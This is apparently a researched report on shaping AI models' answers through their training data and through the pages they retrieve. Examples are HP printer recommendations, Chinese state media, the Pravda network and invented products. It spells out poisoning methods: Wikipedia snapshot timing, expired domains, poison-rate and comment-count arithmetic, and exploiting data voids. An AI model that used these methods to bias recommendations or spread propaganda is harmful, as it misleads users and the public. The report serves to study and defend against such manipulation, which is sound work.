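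The amount of text differs between languages. After removing near-duplicates, Godey and colleagues had 822 billion tokens of French web text, while their English source contained 4.83 trillion. The same number of planted comments would make up about six times as large a share of the French text as of the English. For a language with far fewer speakers than French, the difference would be much greater.

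However, what a model learns in one language partly carries over to others. *Layer of Truth* tested its poisoned models on the same facts in Russian and found that correct answers became less common there too, although the planted statements were in English. The models tended to give unclear answers in Russian instead of the planted ones. If ordinary knowledge carries over in the same way, English reviews of HP would compete with planted comments in Icelandic. A global brand would then have some protection even where little local text exists, and much more than a company known only in Iceland.

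## How does the timing of training help or hinder a manipulator?

The delay between collecting training data and releasing a model hinders a manipulator who needs quick results, but much less so one who can wait. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent flagship models came out between two and six months after their training data ended, so a new page takes at least that long to affect what a released model has learned. But once a page is in an archive of crawled text, developers can keep training models on it for years, even if its author deletes the original.

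### From publication to the archive

Before a review of an HP printer can affect an assistant, a crawler has to save the review, and a developer has to put it in a dataset, pretrain a model on that dataset, then post-train and release the model. The crawl and the release have the clearest public dates.

Common Crawl announces each archive in a short post, such as *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The table combines information from that post and the posts for November 2025 and February, April, May and June 2026.

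| Archive | Crawled | Released | Pages | Addresses never crawled before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | November 6–19 | November 23 | 2.29 billion | 636 million |
| February 2026 | February 6–19 | February 22 | 2.10 billion | 626 million |
| April 2026 | April 10–23 | April 28 | 2.19 billion | 661 million |
| May 2026 | May 8–21 | May 25 | 2.16 billion | 668 million |
| June 2026 | June 2–18 | June 22 | 2.10 billion | 479 million |
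| August 2026 | August 7–20 | August 24 | 2.14 billion | 700 million |

Common Crawl collects and releases new pages quickly. A crawl takes about two weeks, and the archive comes out three to five days later. If a blogger published a review on April 24, the day after the April crawl ended, the May crawl could save it and anyone could download it on May 25, a month after publication.

But each crawl covers only part of the web, and only 23% to 33% of the addresses in these archives were new. A new page needs one of those limited places, whereas a comment under an old article can be saved when the crawler returns to the article. A later crawl may save a page that an earlier one missed, as long as the page is still online. This favours a company with its own website over someone whose comments a moderator may delete.

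### From the cutoff to the release

Developers rarely announce when they assemble a dataset or start a training run, so the knowledge cutoff is the best public guide. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1* give each model's cutoff and release date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) gives its release date. TrustList, a software directory, gives the cutoffs for the two newest models in *GPT-6.2 Astra* and *Claude Fable 5.2*. Their release dates come from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

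| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | May 18, 2026 | November 17, 2026 | 6 months |

The lags for the Claude models are counted from the last day of the cutoff month, so they could be up to a month longer. Google released two Gemini 4 models in the same period, which Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) on October 13 and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) on November 10. Their lags are unknown without a cutoff for either model.

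These lags are much shorter than in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT's training data was more than a year old, but they are still very long compared with search. The journalist's fake ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters reached chatbots' answers through search in less than a day, while the two OpenAI models came out 126 and 183 days after their training cutoffs.

A manipulator who misses a training cutoff by a few days can wait months longer to influence a model's recommendations. A review published on May 1, 2026 was one day too late to be in GPT-6 Astra's training data. If OpenAI collected it by May 18, it could have affected GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out 200 days after the review. A review published on May 22 was too late for both models, but it could have been in Claude Fable 5.1's training data and affected that model's answers from September 1.

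Shoppers may have to wait even longer for a new model if its developer releases it to businesses first. Semafor reported that OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses to give them time to fix security weaknesses the model might exploit.

### Several releases can share one pretraining run

A new version number doesn't always mean new pretraining data. Pretraining a large model takes months and is one of the most expensive steps, so developers often improve the post-training and keep the same base model. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) describes a typical lab in which one team runs the pretraining while others work on post-training the latest base model. The post-training improvements often come out as minor versions. Labs also train smaller models to imitate a large one, so a family of models may come from a single pretraining run.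 Sometimes they release a model built on an unfinished run because it is already better than its predecessor.

Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* fits this description. It lists a training data cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and August 2025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Models with the same cutoff could still come from separate training runs, so Shankar looked for evidence in what the models knew.

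Shankar wrote a multiple-choice quiz from Wikipedia's day-by-day lists of events, with eight options per question, and looked for the date at which each model's errors increased. Errors increase gradually, because models can guess some later events and have read relatively little about the most recent events in their training data, so Shankar used the midpoint of the increase. All of Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 had a midpoint around late December 2025, which suggests they share a pretraining run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had a midpoint around late February 2026, clearly different from GPT-5.5's, which suggests a new run. Shankar warns that some of this speculation could be completely wrong, since the labs publish little that could confirm it.

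Shared runs make feedback misleading as well as slow. Suppose an agency starts promoting HP in February 2026 and sees no change in Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. It might conclude that the campaign had failed, even though neither model's training data included any of the campaign's pages. If one of the models recommended HP more often than Opus 4.7 did, the agency might take credit for a change that probably came from post-training.

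Anthropic's stated cutoffs for these models moved from August 2025 to January 2026 and then to June 2026, about five months at a time. At that pace, a manipulator gets two or three chances a year to see whether new text has had any effect, compared with more than 150 for an SEO consultant who can check a ranking after two days.

### When the stated cutoff is misleading

For each model, Anthropic publishes the date its training data ends and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5's training data ends in July 2025, and its reliable knowledge cutoff is February 2025. The model was trained on text from the five months in between, but its knowledge of that period is less extensive and reliable.

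People keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the web contains little about the last few months before any training cutoff. A printer launched in May, for example, has few reviews by the end of June, so a manipulator could more easily supply a large share of them. This is harder with an established brand because the data already contains older reviews.

The effective cutoff can also be earlier than the stated one because of how developers build their datasets. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) gave models monthly versions of the same Wikipedia articles and checked which version each model assigned the highest probability. For several models, that version was much older than the stated cutoff. They traced the difference to the large amount of old text in new Common Crawl archives and to deduplication software, which often misses slightly different versions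 of the same page and so leaves many old copies in the data. If a company rewrites its product page, copies of the old version may therefore outweigh the new one in training.

Claude Opus 5 is a more recent example. Anthropic gives its cutoff as May 2026, but Shankar found that it did no better on the Wikipedia quiz than the models with a January cutoff. Questions about recent versions of software packages gave the same result, so the choice of quiz probably wasn't the reason. Anthropic may have used the newer data only in a late stage of training, or used very little of it.

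This makes Fable 5.1's two-month lag hard to interpret. Two or three months is very little time to pretrain, post-train and test a large model. If Anthropic started from an older base model and added newer text at the end, a review published in May 2026 may have missed the main pretraining run even though it predates the stated cutoff. The review could still be useful to a manipulator in the late stage, which usually contains much less text, so each page makes up a larger share. But the developer chooses that text more carefully and might not include an ordinary printer review.

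### Schedules that outsiders can't see

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic collects its newest text just before a run starts, the delay gave manipulators at least six more weeks to publish. If it had already fixed the dataset, the delay only made them wait longer for the result. An outsider can't tell which, and wouldn't have known about the delay if Amodei hadn't announced it.

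OpenAI's cutoffs are also hard to interpret. The cutoffs for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are only 18 days apart. OpenAI may have pretrained a new model on slightly newer data, or trained the existing one on a little more text. Only a new pretraining run would give a planted page from before April 30 a second chance to affect the base model.

According to an antitrust ruling quoted by Marie Haynes, Google pretrains Gemini on pages that its search crawler has visited in the last few months. If so, a manipulator's page has to be online during those months to be included. A page that its owner deleted a year earlier might be left out, even if Common Crawl still has a copy.

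Secret schedules are only a small obstacle for a company with its own website, which can publish its pages and leave them up. They matter much more for text that someone will soon remove, such as a spam comment or a false statement on Wikipedia, because it has to be online when the crawler or archive copies the page.

### Text that only has to be online briefly

The best-known study of this problem, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), showed that a developer can end up training on different content from what the dataset's makers saw when they built it. It also showed that a text can enter a dataset even if it is online only briefly.

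Some datasets, mostly collections of captioned images, were lists of web addresses instead of copies of the files. Anyone who downloaded one a year later got whatever those addresses showed by then. Carlini and colleagues found that many of the domain names had expired and were for sale. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. That is about 40,000 of the 400 million images in LAION-400M.

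Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which regularly publishes a snapshot of all its articles for anyone to download. Volunteers undo most malicious edits, often within minutes, but the snapshot keeps whatever text an article contains when the software copies it. The software copied articles in a predictable order, so an outsider could estimate when it would reach a particular one. The researchers combined the accuracy of those estimates with records of how quickly volunteers had undone past edits. They calculated that a manipulator could have got malicious edits into the snapshot's copies of 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, if Wikipedia had no other defences. They called this estimate conservative, but didn't test it by making malicious edits.

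A manipulator who wants to change the article on HP has about a 6.5% chance of success. This is similar to the 4% chance that a comment elsewhere on the web reaches a dataset like Olmo 3's, although only the 4% accounts for filtering. But Wikipedia supplies so little of Dolma 3 that even someone who edited every article would get malicious text into only about 0.004% of the dataset's documents, and few Wikipedia articles are about printers.

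Carlini and colleagues notified the datasets' maintainers and recommended fixes. For the lists of addresses, they suggested publishing a cryptographic hash with each one, a short code calculated from the file's contents that lets a downloader reject any file that has changed. Several maintainers adopted this. The check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as resized images, so developers lose some good data. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying the articles in a random order, or holding back recent edits until volunteers have had time to undo malicious ones. Without relying on Wikipedia to make these changes, a developer could compare two snapshots and discard text that appears only briefly.

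Text datasets built from Common Crawl don't have the expired-domain problem, because Common Crawl distributes the saved pages themselves. Buying an expired domain today changes only what future crawls collect. Short-lived text can still get in, but Common Crawl's announcements give only the dates of a whole crawl, not when it visits a particular site. If the crawler visits an article once a month at an unpredictable time, a comment that a moderator deletes after a day has about a 3% chance of being collected, before any filtering.

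### Old crawls in new datasets

Missing a training cutoff delays a manipulator, but later models can still train on the text. Old Common Crawl archives are permanently available, according to Grounding Page's *Common Crawl Web Corpus*, and developers rely heavily on them. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb. A 2025 investigation by The Atlantic, summarized in PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Amazon among the companies that train on the archives.

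A page that a crawler saves only once can therefore reach several developers and several generations of models. A planted HP review in the November 2025 archive might be too late for one model, but the developer could use the same archive for the next. Each new dataset brings new filters, though, which might remove the review. The review also becomes a smaller share of Common Crawl, which adds about two billion page captures with each new archive.

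A preference that gets into a model can affect its recommendations for a long time. According to TrustList, Anthropic won't retire Fable 5.2 before November 9, 2027, more than 16 months after the model's training data ended. Many users will have moved to newer models by then, but businesses that built products on Fable 5.2 may still be using it.

The manipulator can't withdraw the text once it has been collected for training. If HP discontinues a printer that an agency has praised on hundreds of pages, the model may keep recommending something that nobody can buy. If journalists expose the campaign, the archives still hold dated copies of its pages.

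This timing makes training data a poor way to promote a single product. A printer launched in June 2026 was too late to be included in GPT-6.2 Astra's training data. If the next OpenAI model with newer data came out in the spring of 2027, the printer might already be close to being replaced. A brand name such as HP lasts for decades, so promoting it this way may be worthwhile even if the results are slow. Similarly, manipulating training data would suit someone trying to change opinions about nuclear power over ten years better than someone trying to win an election next month.

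### If training became more frequent

Continual training, in which a developer keeps updating a model with new text instead of training a new one from scratch, would remove much of the delay. With monthly updates, an agency could see the effect of its pages about twelve times a year. It could publish pages about one product and none about a similar one, then compare the model's answers about the two a few weeks later.

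Each update might also take less text to influence. If the share of the training text matters, a poison rate of 0.001% in an update of 100 billion tokens works out as:

100 billion × 0.001% = 1 million tokens

1 million ÷ 50 tokens per comment = 20,000 comments

At the 4% survival rate, the manipulator would have to post about 500,000 comments, compared with 76 million for a training run of 15 trillion tokens. That is still a very large campaign, but automated software could easily carry it out. If the number of documents matters rather than their share of the training data, a smaller update doesn't give the manipulator this advantage.

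However, the effect might not last as long. Further training on clean text can weaken a planted behaviour, and each month's update would bring new reviews of HP's competitors. The agency would probably have to keep publishing, and a campaign that runs for years costs more and is easier to notice than one that only has to succeed once.

Monthly updates would help the developer too. If recommendations of HP rose sharply between March and April, the developer would only have to search a month's new text for the cause, instead of many trillions of tokens. It could also go back to the March version while it searched, without retraining a model from scratch.

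## Have real models already been shaped through their training data?

Governments have very probably shaped what commercial models say about them, though apparently without trying to. The best evidence comes from China, whose official wording is widespread in the Chinese text available for training. Russia's Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to influence models on purpose, but most of the evidence about it concerns pages that chatbots looked up rather than what they learned in training.

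### Official wording in the training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues published six studies of this question in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026). They began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contained about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and the other contained about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

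In the first study, the researchers looked for the same wording in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. Of the 189 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the name. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

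Waight and colleagues describe the 1.64% as about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison is a little unfair, because it includes copies of official wording on any site but includes Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copies of Wikipedia articles in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12.

Most of the matching documents shared only some passages with an official article rather than reprinting it, and just 12% came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Official phrases had evidently spread far beyond the newspapers that first printed them, so a developer who removed only state media sites would have missed most of the matching documents.

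OpenAI's and Anthropic's training sets are secret, so the second study tested their models directly. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially typical of state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it continued with something very close to the last ten. Three GPT models and two Claude models did this for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

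The models' training data almost certainly included these phrases. But some could have come from critics' articles that quoted the government, so the researchers also tested three-sentence passages chosen at random from widely reprinted official articles. The models reproduced some of those too, which suggests that their training data included whole articles. The percentages don't measure how much state media the models were trained on, because the researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorize. A model can also reproduce a slogan without giving answers that are more favorable to the government that wrote it.

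### Does the official text change the answers?

The third study tested cause and effect. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had read very little Chinese, and gave it extra pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other news from state-controlled media on similar topics and from similar dates, or ordinary web text from CulturaX with the documents that matched state media removed. They then trained every version on the same English instructions and asked it, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer.

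After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model won almost 80% of these comparisons, whereas a version no different from the original would win half. The other two kinds of text also made its answers more favourable, but by less. Some of the effect therefore comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind, and some from the government's scripts specifically.

The win rate measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much. The researchers' examples suggest that the difference could be large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democracy, not an autocracy, while the version trained on ordinary web text still called it an autocracy.

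This effect survived post-training, whereas supervised fine-tuning removed most of the brand preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models. But the researchers trained Llama 2 on the official articles at the end of its pretraining, without mixing in other text. As they acknowledge, text from late in training tends to influence a model more than earlier text. The experiment shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but not how much it has changed those of ChatGPT or Claude.

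Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain a commercial model without the official text, so in the fourth study they compared a model's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. They reasoned that a model answering in Chinese draws more heavily on Chinese training text. They translated the answers so that the nine research assistants judging them couldn't tell which language each one came from. The assistants found GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would produce.

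With a language model as the judge, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The larger model from each company showed the bigger difference. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The answers in Chinese were again more favourable. This makes the researchers' own wording a less likely explanation for the result, but it doesn't help identify the cause. Chinese people who write freely about their country may describe it more favourably than English speakers do, and a model would learn that as well. Post-training could also differ between the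 two languages.

### The same pattern in 37 other countries

If state control of the media is the cause, other countries with tightly controlled media should show the same effect. The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Iceland. Each country's media therefore probably supply much of a model's training text about its politics in that language. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models nearly 5,000 questions about these countries' leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language.

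In countries with less press freedom, the models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. In countries with the most press freedom, answers in the two languages were similar or the local ones were slightly more critical. The pattern didn't appear when the researchers asked about China or the United States in the same languages, so it wasn't just the result of a more positive tone in languages such as Turkmen.

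This is still a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including how safe it is for ordinary people to criticize the government online. Such censorship would also affect the training data, but by removing text instead of adding it. The researchers searched for official wording only in the Chinese data, and inferred its influence in the other countries from the answers. A newer dataset from *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) contains 118 million state media articles, which should allow searches for official wording in many more languages.

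Together, the six studies make a good case that state control of the media affects commercial models. Waight and colleagues admit that none of them is decisive alone and that each has other possible explanations. The evidence is weakest for the link between the text the models memorized and the answers they gave, because only the small experiment with Llama 2 tested it directly.

For some models, the language of a question also doesn't reliably predict the answer. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested open models adapted for Ukrainian or Russian use on Russian disinformation. When questioned in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted the disinformation least and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly. A model's national label evidently mattered less than the texts and languages it was trained on.

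### Nobody seems to have done it on purpose

Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been unintentional. They write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence models in the past. The scripted articles were meant for Chinese newspaper readers, and most appeared before chatbots were popular. NIST's definition of poisoning requires an adversary, so this influence doesn't qualify, although its effect on the model is much the same.

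The researchers expect governments to try deliberately to shape models through their training data, if they haven't already. State media have some advantages as training data. They are often free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access or have gone to court to keep their articles out of training. Governments can also make many outlets print the same wording and censor people who disagree.

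### Do newer models behave differently?

The models in the Nature paper were out of date by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated the main tests with models from 2026 and published the results on their project website. *Model Audit* reports the comparison between Chinese and English for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

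Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss a bias that it has in all of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers won only 59% of the comparisons, a smaller gap than GPT-3.5's, but its English answers were already so favourable that there was little room for a difference. A separate comparison between models ranked it as the most pro-China in both languages. DeepSeek is also a Chinese company under Chinese regulation, so its answers may come as much from deliberate post-training as from web text.

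*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the official phrases than older ones. Part of the increase may come from changes to the test. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without commentary and let them write longer answers, but reused the older models' original answers. They did score both groups the same way.

*Cross-National Audit* reports that the pattern across countries also held. The method changed here too, and the researchers now left out any question that a model refused to answer. This matters little for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so its remaining answers may not be typical.

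### A network that may be writing for machines

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in many languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a French government agency exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites. TildeOpen's developers excluded those sites from their model's training data. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of people, a suspected tactic it called "LLM grooming". The network had published 3.6 million articles in a year, and one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder.

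There is some evidence that Russian propagandists are interested in training data. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* quotes John Mark Dougan, a Moscow-based propagandist, who told a meeting there that AI must be trained "from the Russian perspective". The quote shows what Dougan wanted, but not why the Pravda network publishes so much. Republishing articles automatically is cheap, and publishing many of them could also help the network in ordinary search results.

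In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers and identified them as disinformation in about half. News reports and later research papers often cite the result as proof that Russia has corrupted AI training.

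Researchers at the universities of Manchester and Bern disagreed. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticized NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as false. They asked four chatbots 13 questions in Manchester and Bern, repeating each one, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 supported the disinformation, and 34 linked to Pravda sites, usually while casting doubt on the claim.

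All 34 links appeared in answers to very specific questions, five of which the researchers had taken from NewsGuard. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause was probably a "data void", a subject that reliable sources have barely covered, so a chatbot searching for it finds little except propaganda. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links would also have appeared in answers to broader questions.

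These explanations overlap more than the paper's title suggests. Publishing thousands of articles on a subject that nobody else covers is a sensible way to exploit a data void, and the researchers accept that someone could create such a void artificially. Their study shows that ordinary users are unlikely to come across such claims, but not whether the network meant chatbots to find them.

### Learned or looked up?

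Three audits from 2026 give very different figures. The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian foundation, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (December 2026) describes the largest audit, with 6,000 questions and nearly 90,000 answers from five models.

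| Audit | Basis of the questions | Answers repeating or supporting the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories spread by Pravda | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, most of them very specific | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one Russian foundation | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims that mainstream media hadn't covered | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine | Under 10% |

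Much of the difference comes from how the auditors chose their questions and what they counted. GDI deliberately looked for data voids, and its 70% includes answers that repeated a claim while casting doubt on it. When Claude repeated a claim, it presented it as true 28% of the time, compared with 48% for Mistral. Greene and Shapiro found even lower rates for ordinary questions about Ukraine than for questions based on propaganda. Theirs is the most useful figure for estimating how often chatbots mislead their users about the war.

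None of these audits isolates what a model learned in training. Nukta reports that seven of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's test cited Pravda articles as sources, which suggests that they retrieved the articles. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. Alyukov and colleagues chose chatbots connected to search engines, and Demos blamed false material that models found through web searches. In one of GDI's examples, Mistral said that Russia had captured a Ukrainian village. Russian state media had made this claim about a month earlier, in July 2026, so Mistral almost certainly found it by searching. Greene and Shapiro counted links to Kremlin sites without separating learned claims from retrieved ones.

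This also weakens the case against grooming. A model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without linking to anything, so counting links would miss it. Low rates of false answers are more reassuring, because checking answers would also catch learned claims, at least on the subjects tested. But when a chatbot searches, the results may correct a false claim it learned in training or introduce one it didn't.

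### What the archives contain

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, tested what a model had learned. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), it first searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site. It found 37 articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The network publishes a list of its pages' addresses, which makes them easy for crawlers to find.

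Each Common Crawl archive has about two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one archive, they would make up only 0.002% of it, far less than the 1.64% of Chinese documents that match state media. But the 40,000 could make up a much larger share of the text on a little-known subject, such as an invented incident in the war.

The lab then gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could continue the article word for word. The model couldn't search for the article, so it would have had to learn the text in training. But its knowledge cutoff was December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles, so the test couldn't show whether models have learned from Pravda. Newer models could have trained on those 40,000 pages. DFRLab predicts that the pages will almost certainly skew future models' answers, but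 it hasn't measured this.

Older propaganda gave mixed results. The model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which falsely described American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. Another Russian operation had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, but the lab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of the text it tried. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have been trained on them without memorizing them. Most of the text from Glassbridge, Google's name for a group of websites run by Chinese public relations firms, never reached the archive. The sites loaded their articles through scripts, which Common Crawl doesn't run, so it saved empty pages.

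Pravda's claims could also reach training data through other people's sites. An earlier investigation, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that users of X add to misleading posts. Deleting the network's own pages from a dataset wouldn't remove a Wikipedia sentence that repeated one of its claims.

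### Has a company done the same?

None of these studies looked for a company that had deliberately changed a model's learned recommendations, and none documents one. The closest thing to a commercial case is a side result of DFRLab's audit. The Glassbridge sites also carried paid press releases, which, unlike the articles, were in plain text that Common Crawl could save. When given the name of a company from one of these releases, Llama 3.1 405B reliably supplied the company's phone number and web address. It also reproduced most of a press release in which a Chinese state broadcaster promoted a documentary about the Iraq War.

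Paid publicity can therefore get into a commercial developer's model in enough detail for the model to recite it. But DFRLab didn't ask the model to recommend anything, and reciting a company's phone number is closer to Parikh's "name" question than to the "recommend" one. The companies had also presumably paid for the press releases to reach journalists and customers, not language models.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that companies haven't succeeded. If a new version of ChatGPT recommended HP's printers more often than the last one did, nobody outside OpenAI could check whether an agency's pages had been in the training data.

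Proving that the pages caused the change would also require a clean model, trained the same way but without those pages. The laboratory tests with brands included clean models for this reason. Nobody outside OpenAI could train one for ChatGPT, and OpenAI would have little reason to spend that much money on a question about printers. A company that had succeeded in biasing ChatGPT's recommendations would probably not announce it.

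Waight and colleagues had no clean model to compare against, so they used English answers as a baseline for Chinese ones. The same comparison might work for a company that had advertised heavily in one language and not at all in others. But customers' tastes, prices and competitors also vary between countries, so a preference for HP in Polish would be much harder to interpret than praise for a government in a language whose media it controls.

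The researchers think their argument applies to companies as well as states. They expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text on a subject, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and uses a language that is rare in training data and mostly spoken in one country. A smaller study of official vaccination schedules, also in the Nature paper, suggests that public health agencies have influenced models in this way. A national bank or phone company could meet the same conditions just by publishing its usual advertising, but HP would find it harder because it sells printers in dozens of languages. None of these companies could remove criticism from the internet as the Chinese government does, so complaints about a printer or a bank would stay online, where crawlers could collect them.

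## Is it easier to change what a model looks up than what it has learned?

Changing what a model looks up is much easier. People have got assistants to recommend an invented product within hours, but there is no documented case of a company changing a commercial model's learned recommendations. The successes happened too fast to have involved training, though news reports often call them "data poisoning".

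### Too fast for training

The best-known example is the Apollo-9, a smart wristband that China's state broadcaster made up for its annual consumer-rights show in March 2026. Its supposed features included quantum-entanglement sensors. According to *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026), reporters used a tool called Liqing GEO to spread more than a dozen promotional articles, and two mainstream AI models began recommending the wristband within hours. The China Media Project reports that several platforms were recommending it three days later.

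The chatbots must have found the articles by searching, although a researcher Cheng quotes described what happened as companies training AI models to promote their products. Three days is far too short for training, since recent flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic came out at least two months after their training data ended. Alibaba responded that the core reasoning of its Qwen model was unaffected. That could be true even of a chatbot that recommended the wristband, because retrieval doesn't change the weights.

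The fake ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters, which chatbots repeated within a day, worked the same way. Thomas Germain, who wrote the ranking, says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he put it on a personal website with little traffic. The BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, also repeated it. The truth spread quickly too. About a week after the BBC article, a commenter on Schneier on Security asked Grok about the ranking, and Grok replied that Germain had published a deliberately fake article. Grok could only have found the correction by searching.

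Timing is less useful for telling whether an answer came from retrieval or training when the source is Reddit, because posts stay online for years and some developers license them for training. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) recall that AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce after finding an 11-year-old Reddit joke. The joke was old enough to be in the training data, but AI Overviews summarize search results, so the answer more likely came from retrieval. In *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, Koebler (2026) reported that peptide companies had been spamming a subreddit for biohackers. Those posts might eventually enter training data, but the companies could benefit from them in search long before then.

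### What one altered page can do

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) measured how easily models accept a fake brand from the pages they read. They ran searches for 225 products in 15 categories, mostly in Chinese, and saved ten pages for each. In some of the saved pages, they replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one. Then they asked 12 models for recommendations based on the pages.

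When the top three pages named the invented brand, the models recommended it in 13% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. In a smaller test on digital products with six open models, altering only the top page fooled the models in 2% to 27% of cases, while altering a single page further down the list fooled them in 1% to 4%. The study does not cover the hardest part for a real printer company, which is getting its page to the top of the search results.

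Luo and Chen include a table that separates this "web-content pollution" from training poisoning. These are its main differences:

| | Training poisoning | Web-content pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Sabotage | Commercial promotion |
| Where the text goes | The training data | The live web |
| What the attacker plants | Samples with a trigger | Plausible fake reviews |
| Visible sign | Trigger patterns | None |
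| Result | A wrong label | A recommendation for the chosen product |

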